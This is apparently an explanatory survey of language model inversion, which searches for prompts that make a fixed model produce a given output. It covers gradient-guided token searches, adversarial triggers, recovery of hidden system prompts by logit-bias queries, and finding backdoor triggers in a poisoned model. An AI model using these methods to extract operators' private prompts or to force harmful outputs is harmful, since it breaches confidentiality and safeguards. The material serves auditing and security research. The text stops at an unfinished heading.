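# Inverting language models: finding prompts that produce a given output

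## What it means to invert a language model

Language model inversion is the task of finding a prompt that makes a particular language model produce a given text. Ordinarily, a person writes a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, and the model generates a continuation, called the completion. Inversion starts from the completion and looks for prompts that lead to it. The completion may be a sentence the model wrote or one that someone hopes it will never write. The model, called the target model, stays fixed throughout, and the text it should produce is called the target output.

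Two groups took up the problem for different reasons. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts that bring out unwanted statements, so that developers could find them before release. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to recover prompts that a service hides from its users. A prompt that produces the same output as the hidden one but is worded differently could therefore be a good result for the first group and a failure for the second.

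### Running a model forwards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can handle, and V is the number of tokens in that list. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) tries to invert GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Qwen 2.5, which has one of 151,936. Each token enters the model as a one-hot vector, a row of V numbers that are all zero except for a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. The model first replaces this vector with the token's embedding, a much shorter list of numbers fixed during training (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2), and does all its later arithmetic on embeddings.

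The model outputs a next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" as an example. A good model gives "Charles" a high probability as the next token. When "Charles" is added to the text and the model runs again, it gives "Darwin" a high probability. Each run through the network is called a forward pass, so generating this two-token answer takes two passes.

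The probability of a whole completion follows from the product rule. Write q for the prompt and a for an answer made of the tokens a₁ to aₙ. Then

P(a|q) = P(a₁|q) × P(a₂|q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ|q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Suppose "Charles" has probability 0.80 after the question, and "Darwin" has probability 0.95 after the question plus "Charles". The likelihood, P(a|q), is the probability of the whole answer, 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

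Multiplying many probabilities soon gives a number too small for a computer to handle, so researchers add their logarithms instead. The log-probability of the answer is about −0.22 − 0.05 = −0.27, and values nearer zero mean a more probable answer. Many papers flip the sign and describe the goal as minimising the negative log-likelihood, which is equivalent to maximising the log-probability.

Perplexity puts this on a per-token scale. It is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, which here is e^(0.27/2), or about 1.15. In a text with a perplexity of 10, each token is on average as hard to predict as the roll of a ten-sided die. Fluent prose usually scores low and random tokens score very high. The inversion literature applies the measure to two different texts, and a prompt can do very well on one and very badly on the other. Low perplexity of the answer after the prompt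 means that the prompt works, while low perplexity of the prompt itself means that it looks like ordinary language.

Two common methods turn a model's next-token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so each prompt has exactly one completion, which either matches the target output or doesn't. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give different completions. A prompt q then produces the target output a with probability P(a|q).

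An answer's likelihood is loosely connected to whether greedy decoding produces it. If the likelihood is above one half, greedy decoding must produce the answer. The likelihood is the product of the token probabilities, so every token must have a probability above one half, which makes it the most likely token at its step. Jones and colleagues rely on this when they raise the likelihood as a substitute for the yes-or-no condition, which has no gradient to guide a search. But greedy decoding can also produce answers with a very low likelihood. If every token in a ten-token answer is the most likely at its step with a probability of only 0.3, greedy decoding produces the answer even though its likelihood is about six in a million.

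### Running it backwards

Now take away the question and keep only "Charles Darwin". Checking any one candidate question is cheap. The answer's tokens are already known, so a single forward pass over the candidate and the answer together gives every factor in the product. The trouble is the number of candidates. A prompt of m tokens can take V^m forms, and for a vocabulary of 50,000 and ten tokens that is

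50,000¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 × 10⁴⁶

or roughly 10⁴⁷ prompts. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years. Skapars and colleagues put the practical limit of brute force at prompts of a single token.

The forward direction faces the same explosion and gets around it. *N-gram Language Models* (2026) gives the same figure, 10⁴⁷, for the possible ten-word sentences, and offers it as the reason for using the product rule: nobody could tabulate a probability for each sentence, but a model can supply one for each next word. Going backwards with the target model alone, that escape is closed. Its probabilities run from left to right, and there is no way to settle the first word of the question before the others, because whether "wrote" helps depends on whether "Origin" and "Species" are there too. (A reverse language model, trained to predict each token from the tokens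 after it, opens a token-by-token route again, but somebody has to train it.)

An investigator who has the model's weights, however, can guide the search with the gradient with respect to an input token. For each position in the prompt, the gradient gives V slopes, one per entry of the one-hot vector. Each slope is the rate at which the log-probability of the target output changes as that entry increases. The slope for token v minus the slope for token u estimates how much the log-probability would change if v replaced u.

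*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this calculation to fool text classifiers. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the classifier's label for a news story about Soweto from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). The calculation estimates the effect of every possible single swap using one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the slopes. A ten-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 500,000 possible swaps, and testing them directly would take a separate forward pass for each.

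These are only estimates, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes and replacing one token with another is a larger change. The larger the change, the less accurate the linear prediction. Jones and colleagues' search method, ARCA, therefore uses gradients to shortlist tokens and then computes the true score of each.

Even a perfect search would face another difficulty, because an output may have several correct prompts or none. "Which naturalist sailed on the Beagle?" may also lead to "Charles Darwin". Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, describe the relation between prompts and responses as many-to-many, since sampling also lets one prompt produce many responses. Jones and colleagues point out that some target outputs may have no prompt that produces them under greedy decoding.

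### Three goals under one name

Many prompts can produce the same output, so it matters which ones a researcher would accept. Researchers use the word "inversion" for at least three different goals.

The most permissive goal is to find any prompt that works. Suhail and colleagues define prompt inversion this way, accepting any token sequence whose response falls within a chosen distance of the target output, although their title refers to "near-exact prompt reconstruction". This definition allows a string of unrelated word fragments, or the prompt "Repeat after me: Charles Darwin". When reversing a model, Jones and colleagues also require that the prompt and output share no tokens, which rules out literal copying but not gibberish.

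A stricter goal is to find natural prompts, meaning readable prompts that a person might plausibly write and that do not dictate the output. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, give the example of the target "over the lazy dog". An instruction to repeat the phrase elicits it, and so does "The quick brown fox jumps". Both are readable, but only the second shows an association that the model learned in training. The paper's method aims for varied prompts as well as fluent ones, since the single best prompt would reveal only one route to the output. For Darwin, the search should ideally find both the question about the book and the question about the ship.

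Exact recovery means finding the prompt that somebody used. If the user asked about the book, the question about the ship is wrong, even if it reliably leads to the same answer. Skapars and colleagues write this requirement as a scoring function that equals zero for the original prompt and is above zero for every other prompt. They concede that the text of a greedy completion cannot guarantee such a function, because other prompts may produce the same text and also score zero. This is obvious for an answer as short as "Charles Darwin". Fewer prompts produce a long and unusual answer, but there may still be more than one.

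Auditors mostly pursue the two goals that don't involve an original prompt, because usually there isn't one. They start with a worrying behaviour and ask whether any prompt produces it. Jones and colleagues argue that some failures are too rare in training data, or too counterintuitive, for people to find with handwritten test prompts, yet would be harmful after release. Their example is a future system that wipes bank accounts. Other failures are backdoors, behaviours that somebody has deliberately planted in a model and that a particular trigger sets off. Skapars and colleagues used inversion to find six such triggers in a poisoned model. An unreadable prompt may be exactly what an auditor needs to find a backdoor, but natural prompts matter much more for judging what ordinary users will encounter. Security researchers study whether an existing prompt that somebody wants to keep private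 can be recovered, and a different prompt with the same effect would not leak its contents. A deployed model generally has a system prompt, which Jurafsky and Martin explain is a text of instructions that the service silently places before whatever the user types. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, give the leaking of private information from system prompts as a reason to study recovery.

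### What the investigator can see

How well an investigator can invert a language model depends on their access to it. With the weights, they can compute the likelihood of any answer after any prompt and take gradients, which ARCA and other gradient-guided searches need. With only output probabilities, they can't take gradients, but they still see the distribution over the vocabulary at each generation step, or at least its top few entries. With only text, they see the generated tokens and nothing about the alternatives.

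Those unseen alternatives carry a surprising amount of information about the prompt. The top token may well be the same after "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" and after the question about the Beagle, but the thousands of small probabilities below it differ. Morris and colleagues trained one model to reconstruct prompts from the full next-token distribution of Llama 2 Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and another to reconstruct them from its text output. On the same collection of prompts, the first model recovered 23.4% exactly and the second recovered none. The second model was an early baseline, so its score doesn't set an upper limit on how many prompts can be recovered from text.

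*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of text-only access. In one, the attacker sees a single output of a user's hidden prompt. In the other, the attacker can query a service repeatedly and collect many outputs that depend on the same system prompt.

Users who see only a model's text output can sometimes recover its probabilities too. Some services let users add a bonus to the score of a chosen token. Morris and colleagues show that the smallest bonus that moves a token into first place reveals how far it was behind the top token, and that repeating this for every token recovers the whole distribution. The number of queries is the vocabulary size times the bits of precision wanted, so Llama 2's 32,000 tokens at 16 bits require about half a million queries, which is a lot but far fewer than 10⁴⁷.

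### Bayes' rule

One formula ties the three goals together. Bayes' rule turns the probability that a language model supplies, that of an answer after a prompt, into the one that inversion asks about:

P(q|a) = P(a|q) × P(q) / P(a)

The probability that q was the prompt, given the answer a, equals the probability of a given q, times the probability that someone would write q, divided by the overall probability of a. P(a|q) is the likelihood, P(q) is the prior, and P(q|a) is the posterior. Computing P(a) exactly would require adding up likelihood times prior over every possible prompt, which is infeasible. But P(a) is the same for every prompt, so the posterior is proportional to likelihood times prior, which is enough to compare two prompts.

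In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) estimate the prior without any new machinery, by applying the product rule to the prompt's own tokens. A sentence people might write then gets a far higher P(q) than a jumble. They argue that we should expect unreadable prompts from a search that maximises P(a|q) alone, since that quantity does not favour a question over gibberish. Li and colleagues reach the same formula by considering how to train a prompt-writing model. With their fluency and variety terms at full weight, the best possible model draws prompts from the posterior.

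Finding any prompt that produces a given output requires only a high likelihood, which is the probability of the output given the prompt. Finding a natural prompt also requires a high prior, which is the probability of the prompt itself, though a fluent request to repeat the answer can still score well on both. Recovering the exact prompt means ranking candidates by their posterior probability, and this ranking can be no better than the prior used to compute it. For example, a general language model used as the prior may give a sensible probability to a schoolchild's question about Darwin but far too low a probability to a company's system prompt full of product codes.

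## Deciding what counts as a solution

Before searching for a prompt that produces a given output, an investigator needs a test for whether a prompt succeeds. If the target output is "Charles Darwin", one investigator might accept a prompt that makes the model write "Charles Darwin was an English naturalist", while another might require the name alone. A third might accept a prompt that works only one time in five. The choice of test largely determines which prompts the search returns.

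### The test a prompt has to pass

Jones and colleagues have the model generate exactly as many tokens as the target contains, then compare the two texts. They call this an exact match, but it checks only the start of the answer, since it ignores whatever the model would have written next. An investigator who wants the model to write "Charles Darwin" and stop has to end the target with the end-of-text token, which a model produces when its answer is finished. This makes the test harder to pass, because the target's likelihood is multiplied by the probability of that extra token, which is below one.

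Li and colleagues also use a looser test, which pairs a question about the response with the answer that the response should support. Their example is "Why do veins appear blue?" with the answer "due to deoxygenated blood", a common misconception. A second language model judges whether a response supports that answer. This test suits an auditor who cares more about a false claim than about its wording. However, the judging model can make mistakes, and the likelihood of any single wording no longer measures success.

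The test also needs a decoding rule. With greedy decoding, a prompt either produces the target output or doesn't. If the service samples its answers, a threshold on the likelihood of that output is more useful, such as 0.2 for a prompt that should work once in five tries on average.

A prompt that meets a threshold above 0.5 also passes the greedy test, because every token of the answer must then be the most likely one at its step. Jones and colleagues state this guarantee for "at least 0.5", which is slightly too loose because two tokens can tie at exactly 0.5.

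The guarantee fails below one half, and *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) contains a construction that rules out any lower threshold. As an invented example, suppose that after some prompt the model begins its answer with "The" with probability 0.55 and with "Charles" with probability 0.45. After "Charles" it always writes "Darwin", while after "The" it spreads its probability evenly over ten continuations. "Charles Darwin" is then the most probable answer, at 0.45 against 0.055 for each rival, but greedy decoding cannot produce it because it starts with "The".

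The guarantee also limits sampling. If no prompt makes greedy decoding produce an output, then no prompt gives that output a probability above 0.5. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) extends this to other decoding strategies, including top-k sampling and beam search. The extension works for top-k sampling, which draws from the k most probable tokens and keeps them in the same order of probability. It doesn't work for beam search, which carries several partial answers forward and returns the most probable one at the end. In the invented case, beam search with two partial answers would return "Charles Darwin" every time.

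Prompt length is another choice. Jones and colleagues fix it at between two and eight tokens before each search and leave adaptive lengths to others as a possible improvement. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues start with one token and lengthen the prompt until a search succeeds, up to a limit of ten tokens. Nando Tezoh and colleagues change the length during the search by inserting and deleting tokens.

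To compare prompts of different lengths fairly, the prior must include the probability that each prompt ends where it does. Multiplying the probabilities of a prompt's tokens gives only the probability that a text begins with those tokens, so "Who wrote" always scores at least as well as "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", which begins with the same words. The formula for P(q) in *BayesPrompt* has no factor for where the prompt ends.

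### Three objectives

Whatever the test, the investigator must also decide whether they want one prompt or many, and how much they care that somebody might write it. Most of the literature pursues one of three objectives:

- maximise P(a|q), which asks for the prompt that works best;
- maximise P(a|q) × P(q), which asks for the single most probable prompt given the output;
- sample from P(q|a), which asks for many prompts, each turning up as often as its posterior probability warrants.

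The training objective of Li and colleagues contains all three as special cases. For a model that writes prompts, they maximise

E[log P(a|q)] + β₁ H + β₂ E[log P(q)]

where E is an average over the prompts that the model writes, H is their entropy (a measure of variety), and β₁ and β₂ are weights that the researcher chooses. With both weights at zero, the best possible model writes the prompt with the highest likelihood every time. With β₂ = 1 and β₁ = 0, it always writes the prompt with the highest product of likelihood and prior. With both at 1, it draws from the posterior.

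Researchers often set the weight on the prior by hand. To get more natural prompts, Jones and colleagues add the prompt's average log-probability per token, multiplied by 0, 0.5 or 1. Because this is an average rather than a sum, the prior of an eight-token prompt has about a seventh of the weight it would have under Bayes' rule, given the same weight on the likelihood. A search with this term favours fluent prompts, but the prompt it scores highest may not be the most probable one given the output.

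An invented example shows how far apart the objectives can be. Suppose that only three prompts could have led to "Charles Darwin", with these made-up probabilities:

| Prompt | Prior P(q) | Likelihood P(a\|q) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which naturalist sailed on the Beagle?" | 10⁻¹² | 0.30 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.97 |
| "Repeat after me: Charles Darwin" | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.95 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.03 |
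| An unreadable string of tokens | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.99 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ |

Maximising the likelihood, P(a|q), gives the string, while maximising the product of likelihood and prior gives the question. In a hundred draws from the posterior, the question would appear about 97 times and the request to repeat the name about three times. The string would appear roughly once in 3 × 10²⁷ draws.

The likelihood can't exceed 1, so no prompt can have a likelihood more than about 3.3 times that of the question. Ratios between priors have no such limit, and here the priors differ by 28 orders of magnitude, so even a rough prior is enough to remove gibberish. A rough prior is much less reliable for removing copying prompts. If people asked chatbots to repeat this name as often as they asked about the Beagle, both prompts would have a prior of 10⁻¹², and the copying prompt would get 76% of the posterior.

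### Why searches still return strings

Nando Tezoh and colleagues call the maximisation of P(a|q) ill-posed and blame this for the unreadable prompts. A problem is ill-posed if its solution doesn't exist, isn't unique, or can change abruptly when the data change slightly. At a fixed prompt length, a best prompt always exists because there are finitely many candidates. But many prompts may give the output almost the same probability, in which case a little extra training of the target model, or one more token of length, can make a completely different prompt the best one.

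If prompts can be any length, there may be no best one, since a longer prompt might always do slightly better. A proper prior solves this problem. The products P(a|q) × P(q) over all prompts add up to P(a), which is at most 1, so at most a thousand prompts can have a product above one thousandth. A similar limit holds for any positive threshold, so only finitely many prompts can beat any given one, and there must be a best.

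None of this guarantees that a search will find the best prompt, because unreadable strings far outnumber questions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10²⁰ strings work as well as the one in the table and each has the same prior of 10⁻⁴⁰. Their combined prior is 10²⁰ × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10⁻²⁰, a hundred-millionth of the prior of the single question about the Beagle. Draws from the posterior would still almost never include one of these strings. But a search that starts from random tokens and climbs towards higher likelihood could end at any of the 10²⁰ unreadable strings, compared with perhaps a few thousand sensible questions.

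A search that changes one token at a time doesn't get out of this region even when the prior is added to its objective. Replacing one token of gibberish with an ordinary word hardly makes the prompt more fluent, and it may well stop the prompt from producing the output. To reach the question, the search would have to pass through many prompts worse than the one it already has. Nando Tezoh and colleagues started from random ten-token prompts for 371 question-answer pairs, and a gradient-guided search with a fluency term still returned prompts with almost no fluency. A good objective therefore can't make up for a bad starting point, so the two have to be chosen separately.

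### Degenerate prompts and the bans against them

A degenerate prompt meets the formal goal, but the investigator learns little from it. The three kinds are unreadable prompts, prompts that contain the output for the model to copy, and fluent prompts unrelated to the output.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues define unreadable prompts numerically. A pseudoprompt makes the answer at least as probable as the original question does, but has fluency close to zero. This definition suits a benchmark where the original question is known, but an auditor usually has no original question to compare with. It also excludes equally unreadable strings that work slightly less well than the original question.

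Any method that rewards success alone tends to favor prompts that copy the target, because language models are good at repetition. In some of Li and colleagues' training runs, the prompt-writing model learned to produce mostly prompts that repeated the target. For the phrase "most inexhaustible source of magic", it wrote "repeat after me" followed by the same phrase.

A quirk of the model might make it continue an unrelated fluent prompt, such as "The ferry to the island leaves at noon", with "Charles Darwin". Nando Tezoh and colleagues describe earlier work in which a fluency term produced readable prompts with little resemblance to the original questions. Whether such a prompt is useful depends on the purpose. It doesn't help recover somebody's question, but if the output were an insult, an auditor would hope to find an innocent sentence that triggers it.

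Researchers try to exclude degenerate prompts with simple bans. To prevent copying, Jones and colleagues forbid the prompt and output from sharing a token. Tokenisers generally treat "Darwin" and "DARWIN" differently, so a request to rewrite "CHARLES DARWIN" in ordinary capitals may still pass, and so may a request to translate the name from Chinese. The rule also excludes good prompts. If the target contains "of" and "the", the prompt can't contain either word in the same form, which rules out a large share of English sentences.

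Jones and colleagues noticed that many nonsensical results were lists of capitalised words, so they allowed only lower-case tokens in one experiment, which targeted the names of the 100 US senators at the time. ARCA's average success rate fell from 72% to 55% on GPT-2 and from 58% to 41% on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Odd prompts still got through, such as "runoff embattled elector", which leads GPT-2 to produce "Jon Ossoff".

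They also tried forcing each prompt to begin with a natural phrase such as "She said" or "LeBron James". This guarantees only a readable opening. One result was "LeBron James OMG chill", which GPT-2 completed with an expletive. A limit on perplexity applies to the whole prompt and removes most gibberish, but a polite request to repeat the answer and the sentence about the ferry both pass easily. Rejecting the ferry sentence requires measuring whether the prompt and output belong together, which none of these restrictions does.

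### Whether any prompt exists

When a search fails, it may be because no prompt produces the output. On three-token toxic comments, every method that Jones and colleagues tested failed more often than it succeeded. They therefore also report a success rate that counts only outputs for which at least one run of any method found a prompt. By this measure, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time with GPT-2. The adjustment is reasonable for comparing methods, but it excludes every output on which all three methods failed. Some of those outputs may have prompts that the methods missed, in which case 58% overstates how often ARCA finds a prompt when one exists.

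Under greedy decoding, prompts of a fixed length cannot produce most longer outputs. Each prompt has only one greedy completion of a given length, so with a vocabulary of V tokens, the V^m prompts of m tokens can produce at most V^m of the V^n possible outputs of n tokens. If V is 50,000, ten-token prompts can produce at most one in 50,000 of the possible eleven-token outputs. Nearly all of those outputs are gibberish, though, so this bound does not show how many sensible sentences cannot be produced.

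Meyer and colleagues prove a similar limit for soft prompts, which are lists of embedding-like vectors that need not match any real tokens. Even with soft prompts, the computer's finite precision makes very similar inputs indistinguishable. If the vectors have d entries and lie within a radius r, and the model can't register differences smaller than ε, then m vectors give at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) distinguishable inputs. Comparing this with V^n gives a critical output length:

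n = m × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V

Beyond that length, some outputs have no soft prompt of m vectors that produces them. The upper bound on the share of reachable outputs then shrinks by a factor of V with each additional token. They also show that, under a stronger assumption about precision, the total number of reachable outputs is finite no matter how long the prompt is.

They tested the prediction by optimising soft prompts to produce book passages and random token strings. Success stayed high up to a certain output length, then fell sharply. This length grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and it was greater for book passages than for random strings. The simplest version of the formula overestimated the measured growth by a factor of about 8 to 20, depending on the model. A refined version reduced this to between 4.6 and 10.8, so the abstract's claim of a factor below 10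 is slightly optimistic for some models. The formula is looser still for real prompts, since a soft-prompt vector can store far more than a token.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that transformers of the usual design can produce almost any output, given the right input. In their proof, each block normalises its input x to a limited size, computes a function f of the result, and adds x back. Because f is bounded, for a target output y the map from x to y − f(normalised x) sends a large enough ball into itself. A classical theorem then guarantees a point that the map leaves unchanged, and this point is an input that produces y.

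The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of input. Jiang and Haghtalab assume exact real numbers and choose an input vector for every position at which they read an output. In this way they got GPT-2 to output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which can't have been in its training data. Inversion requires a prompt made of tokens from the model's vocabulary, after which the model continues on its own. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems don't directly cover that case.

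Even for a single-token target, there may in principle be no prompt that gives that token the highest score. The last layer of a model has a weight vector for each token and computes the token's score by multiplying that vector with the model's internal state. If one token's vector is a weighted average of the others, its score is the same average of their scores, so it can never be the highest. (Some models also add a bias term to each score, which complicates the geometry.) Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, checked 150 public models. They found such tokens in 13 of the 143 translation models and in none of the seven language models, and the affected tokens were mostly rare and noisy. This obstacle can probably be ignored for most targets, but even if the last layer could rank a token first, there may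 be no prompt that produces the necessary internal state.

### Reachable outputs

Bhargava and colleagues approach the question through control theory, which studies how to steer a system with an outside input. Their system is a language model with some text already in its context, the initial state x₀. The control input is a prompt u, placed before that text. An output y is reachable from x₀ if some u makes greedy decoding produce y immediately after x₀. A model is k-ε controllable on a set of pairs (x₀, y) if y is unreachable with prompts of up to k tokens in at most a fraction ε of the pairs.

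Their theorem concerns a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer in which tokens exchange information. At each position of x₀, the layer's output is a weighted average of contributions from the prompt and from x₀ itself. Suppose an investigator wants the layer to produce the output Y*. Without a prompt, x₀ produces some output of its own, and part of it lies at right angles to Y*. The prompt has to cancel that part. Write Y⊥ᵢ for the part at position i. No prompt of k tokens can produce Y* if, at any position,

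‖Y⊥ᵢ‖ > k γᵢ, where γᵢ = σ_v M_u e^α / gᵢ and α = σ_q σ_key M_u M_x / √d_key

The σ terms are the largest factors by which the layer's value, query and key matrices can stretch a vector. M_u and M_x are the maximum lengths of the vectors for the prompt and for x₀, d_key is the number of entries in a key vector, and gᵢ is the total unnormalised attention from position i to x₀. In effect, γᵢ limits how much of the unwanted part each prompt token can cancel. If the unwanted part has length 6 and γᵢ is 0.5, no prompt with fewer than 12 tokens can succeed. The theorem doesn't determine whether a prompt with 12 or more tokens can.

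The theorem can only show that an output is unreachable, and it covers a single layer, whereas a language model stacks many layers with other operations in between. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of the field, explains that the lower bound on what is reachable comes from prompts researchers have found.

Bhargava and colleagues took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b or Llama-7b produce a chosen token next. They succeeded over 97% of the time when the target was the token that really followed in the article, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 most likely tokens according to the model. When they picked targets evenly from the whole ranking, from the most to the least likely token, the success rate for Falcon-7b was 46.43%.

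The real next token often ranks high on the model's list before anyone adds a prompt, which makes the 97% less impressive. The 46% is more surprising because some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets that the search reached, those with a low starting rank didn't need longer prompts. A low initial probability therefore doesn't guarantee that no prompt can produce an output. The search may also have missed prompts that work for some of the remaining 54%.

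All these targets are single tokens, and a target counts as reachable even if the prompt is unreadable or contains the target. Restricting prompts to sensible language would shrink the reachable set by an unknown amount. Bhargava and colleagues mention an earlier analysis by Soatto and colleagues that considers only "meaningful sentences", but reject this restriction as too far from practice.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, reintroduce plausibility by drawing prompts at random from a distribution the researcher chooses. They measure properties of the response, such as length or formality, and divide the possible values into N bins. To be 1 − δ confident of finding every bin that a random prompt hits with probability at least p, they need at least log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) samples, and never fewer than N. For ten bins, p = 0.01 and 95% confidence, they need 528 samples.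 They found that models often failed to reach all the desired values even on simple tasks, and that results varied greatly with the model and the task.

In this framework, a bin is "unreachable" if prompts from the chosen distribution hit it with probability less than p. If the distribution consists of realistic user prompts, this definition is close to what an auditor wants to know about ordinary use. It doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the trigger may be a string that the distribution almost never produces.

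## Searching token by token with gradients

The most direct way to look for a prompt is a coordinate search, which starts with some tokens, changes one position at a time, and keeps the changes that make the target output more probable. Testing every token at every position takes a lot of compute, since one sweep over a ten-token prompt requires about 500,000 forward passes with GPT-2's vocabulary. One sweep is rarely enough, because the best token at one position depends on its neighbours.

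HotFlip estimates the effect of every replacement from a single gradient, a shortcut that later methods share. AutoPrompt, ARCA and GCG also run the model on the most promising replacements and choose among them by their true scores.

### One gradient for the whole vocabulary

Fix a position in the prompt, and let g(v) be the log-probability of the target output when token v stands there. The model works on embeddings, so g has a value for any vector placed at that position, including vectors that belong to no token. It therefore has a gradient. If u is the current token and e_u its embedding, the first-order (straight-line) estimate for another token v is

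g(v) ≈ g(u) + (e_v − e_u) · ∇g(u)

The terms that involve only u are the same for every candidate, so ranking the vocabulary requires only e_v · ∇g(u), the dot product of each token's embedding with the gradient. Differentiating with respect to the one-hot vector gives the same values, because raising the entry for v slightly adds a small multiple of e_v to the embedding at that position.

For the smallest GPT-2, the ranking takes 50,257 × 768, or about 39 million, multiplications. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) point out in *AutoPrompt* that this is only as much work as the last step of every forward pass, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token. A sweep that tests only the 32 highest-ranked tokens at each of ten positions needs 320 forward passes for the tests, plus ten gradient computations.

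In this invented example of one update, the target output is "Charles Darwin", the current prompt is "Beagle lamp voyage", and the search is replacing "lamp". For simplicity, each word is one token and each embedding has two entries. The target's log-probability is now −6.0, a probability of about 0.25%, and the gradient at "lamp" is (2, −1). The search will test the three tokens with the highest estimates.

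| Token | Embedding | Dot product | Estimated log-probability | Exact log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp (current) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| guild | (2.8, −1.5) | 7.1 | +0.8 | −7.2 |
| naturalist | (1.4, −0.6) | 3.4 | −2.9 | −1.6 |
| captain | (1.6, 0.4) | 2.8 | −3.5 | −4.1 |
| ship | (1.0, 0.2) | 1.8 | −4.5 | not tested |
| soup | (−0.5, 0.8) | −1.8 | −8.1 | not tested |

"Naturalist" scores best, raising the probability of "Charles Darwin" to about 20%. The search keeps it and moves on to another position in the prompt, which is now "Beagle naturalist voyage".

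### Where the estimate goes wrong

The token with the best estimate, "guild", turns out to be worse than the lamp. Its estimated log-probability was above zero, which is impossible. The estimate is linear, so it keeps rising as one moves in the gradient's direction. The ranking therefore tends to favour tokens whose embeddings lie far in that direction, where the estimate is least reliable.

Calculus gives a rough idea of how fast the error grows. If the curvature of g between the two embeddings is never more than L, the error is at most

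(L/2) × ‖e_v − e_u‖²

so doubling the distance can quadruple the error. In the example, "guild" is a little over twice as far from "lamp" as "naturalist" is, and its estimate is off by 8.0 instead of 1.3. The bound is of little practical use, since nobody knows L in advance for a large transformer, but it explains why the later methods don't take the gradient's first choice on trust.

Testing a shortlist catches tokens like "guild", whose estimates are too good, but not good tokens whose poor estimates keep them off the shortlist. The example search would miss "ship" even if it were the best replacement. A longer shortlist reduces this risk but requires one more forward pass for each added token. With a shortlist of one, the search would have tested only "guild".

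Swapping several tokens at once introduces another error. Each estimate is made with the other tokens held fixed, so adding up the estimates for two swaps ignores how the new tokens affect each other. Swapping in "Origin" or "Species" alone may barely raise the probability of "Charles Darwin", while swapping in both may raise it a lot. A search that changes one position at a time avoids this error, but it may never find such a pair if neither word helps without the other.

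### From flipped characters to prompts

HotFlip searched over characters, where the alphabet is small, and chose changes using the gradient estimates alone. To combine several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search, which keeps a handful of partly altered texts and extends each one. They recomputed the gradient after every flip so each new estimate took the earlier flips into account. With b texts in the beam and r flips, this needs about b × r forward and backward passes. Computing the exact effect of every possible flip instead would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. The method also handles insertions and deletions by treating each as a series of flips that shift the remaining characters of a word.

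This worked very well on characters. With a beam of ten, the search made a news classifier give a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the articles. It worked much less well on whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, so that a film review would keep its meaning. Under these and a few related rules, they could fool the classifier with one or two swaps on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labeled correctly.

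In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) dropped the requirement to preserve meaning and looked for a short string, the trigger, that would change a model's behaviour when placed in front of any input. They started from a repeated filler such as "the the the" and averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs. For each position they took the k tokens with the best estimated loss, then went through the positions from left to right with a beam search that scored candidates by their actual loss on the batch. For a film-review classifier, the search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

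They also applied the method to GPT-2, aiming for a kind of content rather than exact wording. They argue that a strong language model continues whatever the user has typed, so no trigger could force one particular sentence regardless of the input. Inversion avoids this problem because the investigator controls the whole prompt and needs it to work only once.

AutoPrompt simplified the search into a form later work could build on. It takes one position, ranks the vocabulary by dot product, runs the model on the top k candidates and keeps the prompt with the highest probability. Shin and colleagues used it to find out what BERT and RoBERTa had learned. Both are masked language models, which fill in a blank anywhere in a text instead of continuing it. The prompts had to work for a whole task, so they chose candidates on one batch of examples and compared them on another. They note that moving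 the method to a model like GPT-2 only requires putting the predicted token at the end.

The best prompt AutoPrompt found for judging film reviews with RoBERTa consisted of the review, the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" and a blank. It reached 91.4% accuracy on the test set, against 85.2% for a handwritten prompt ending in "this movie was". The words AutoPrompt added don't form a readable phrase, and its objective doesn't reward readability.

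### ARCA

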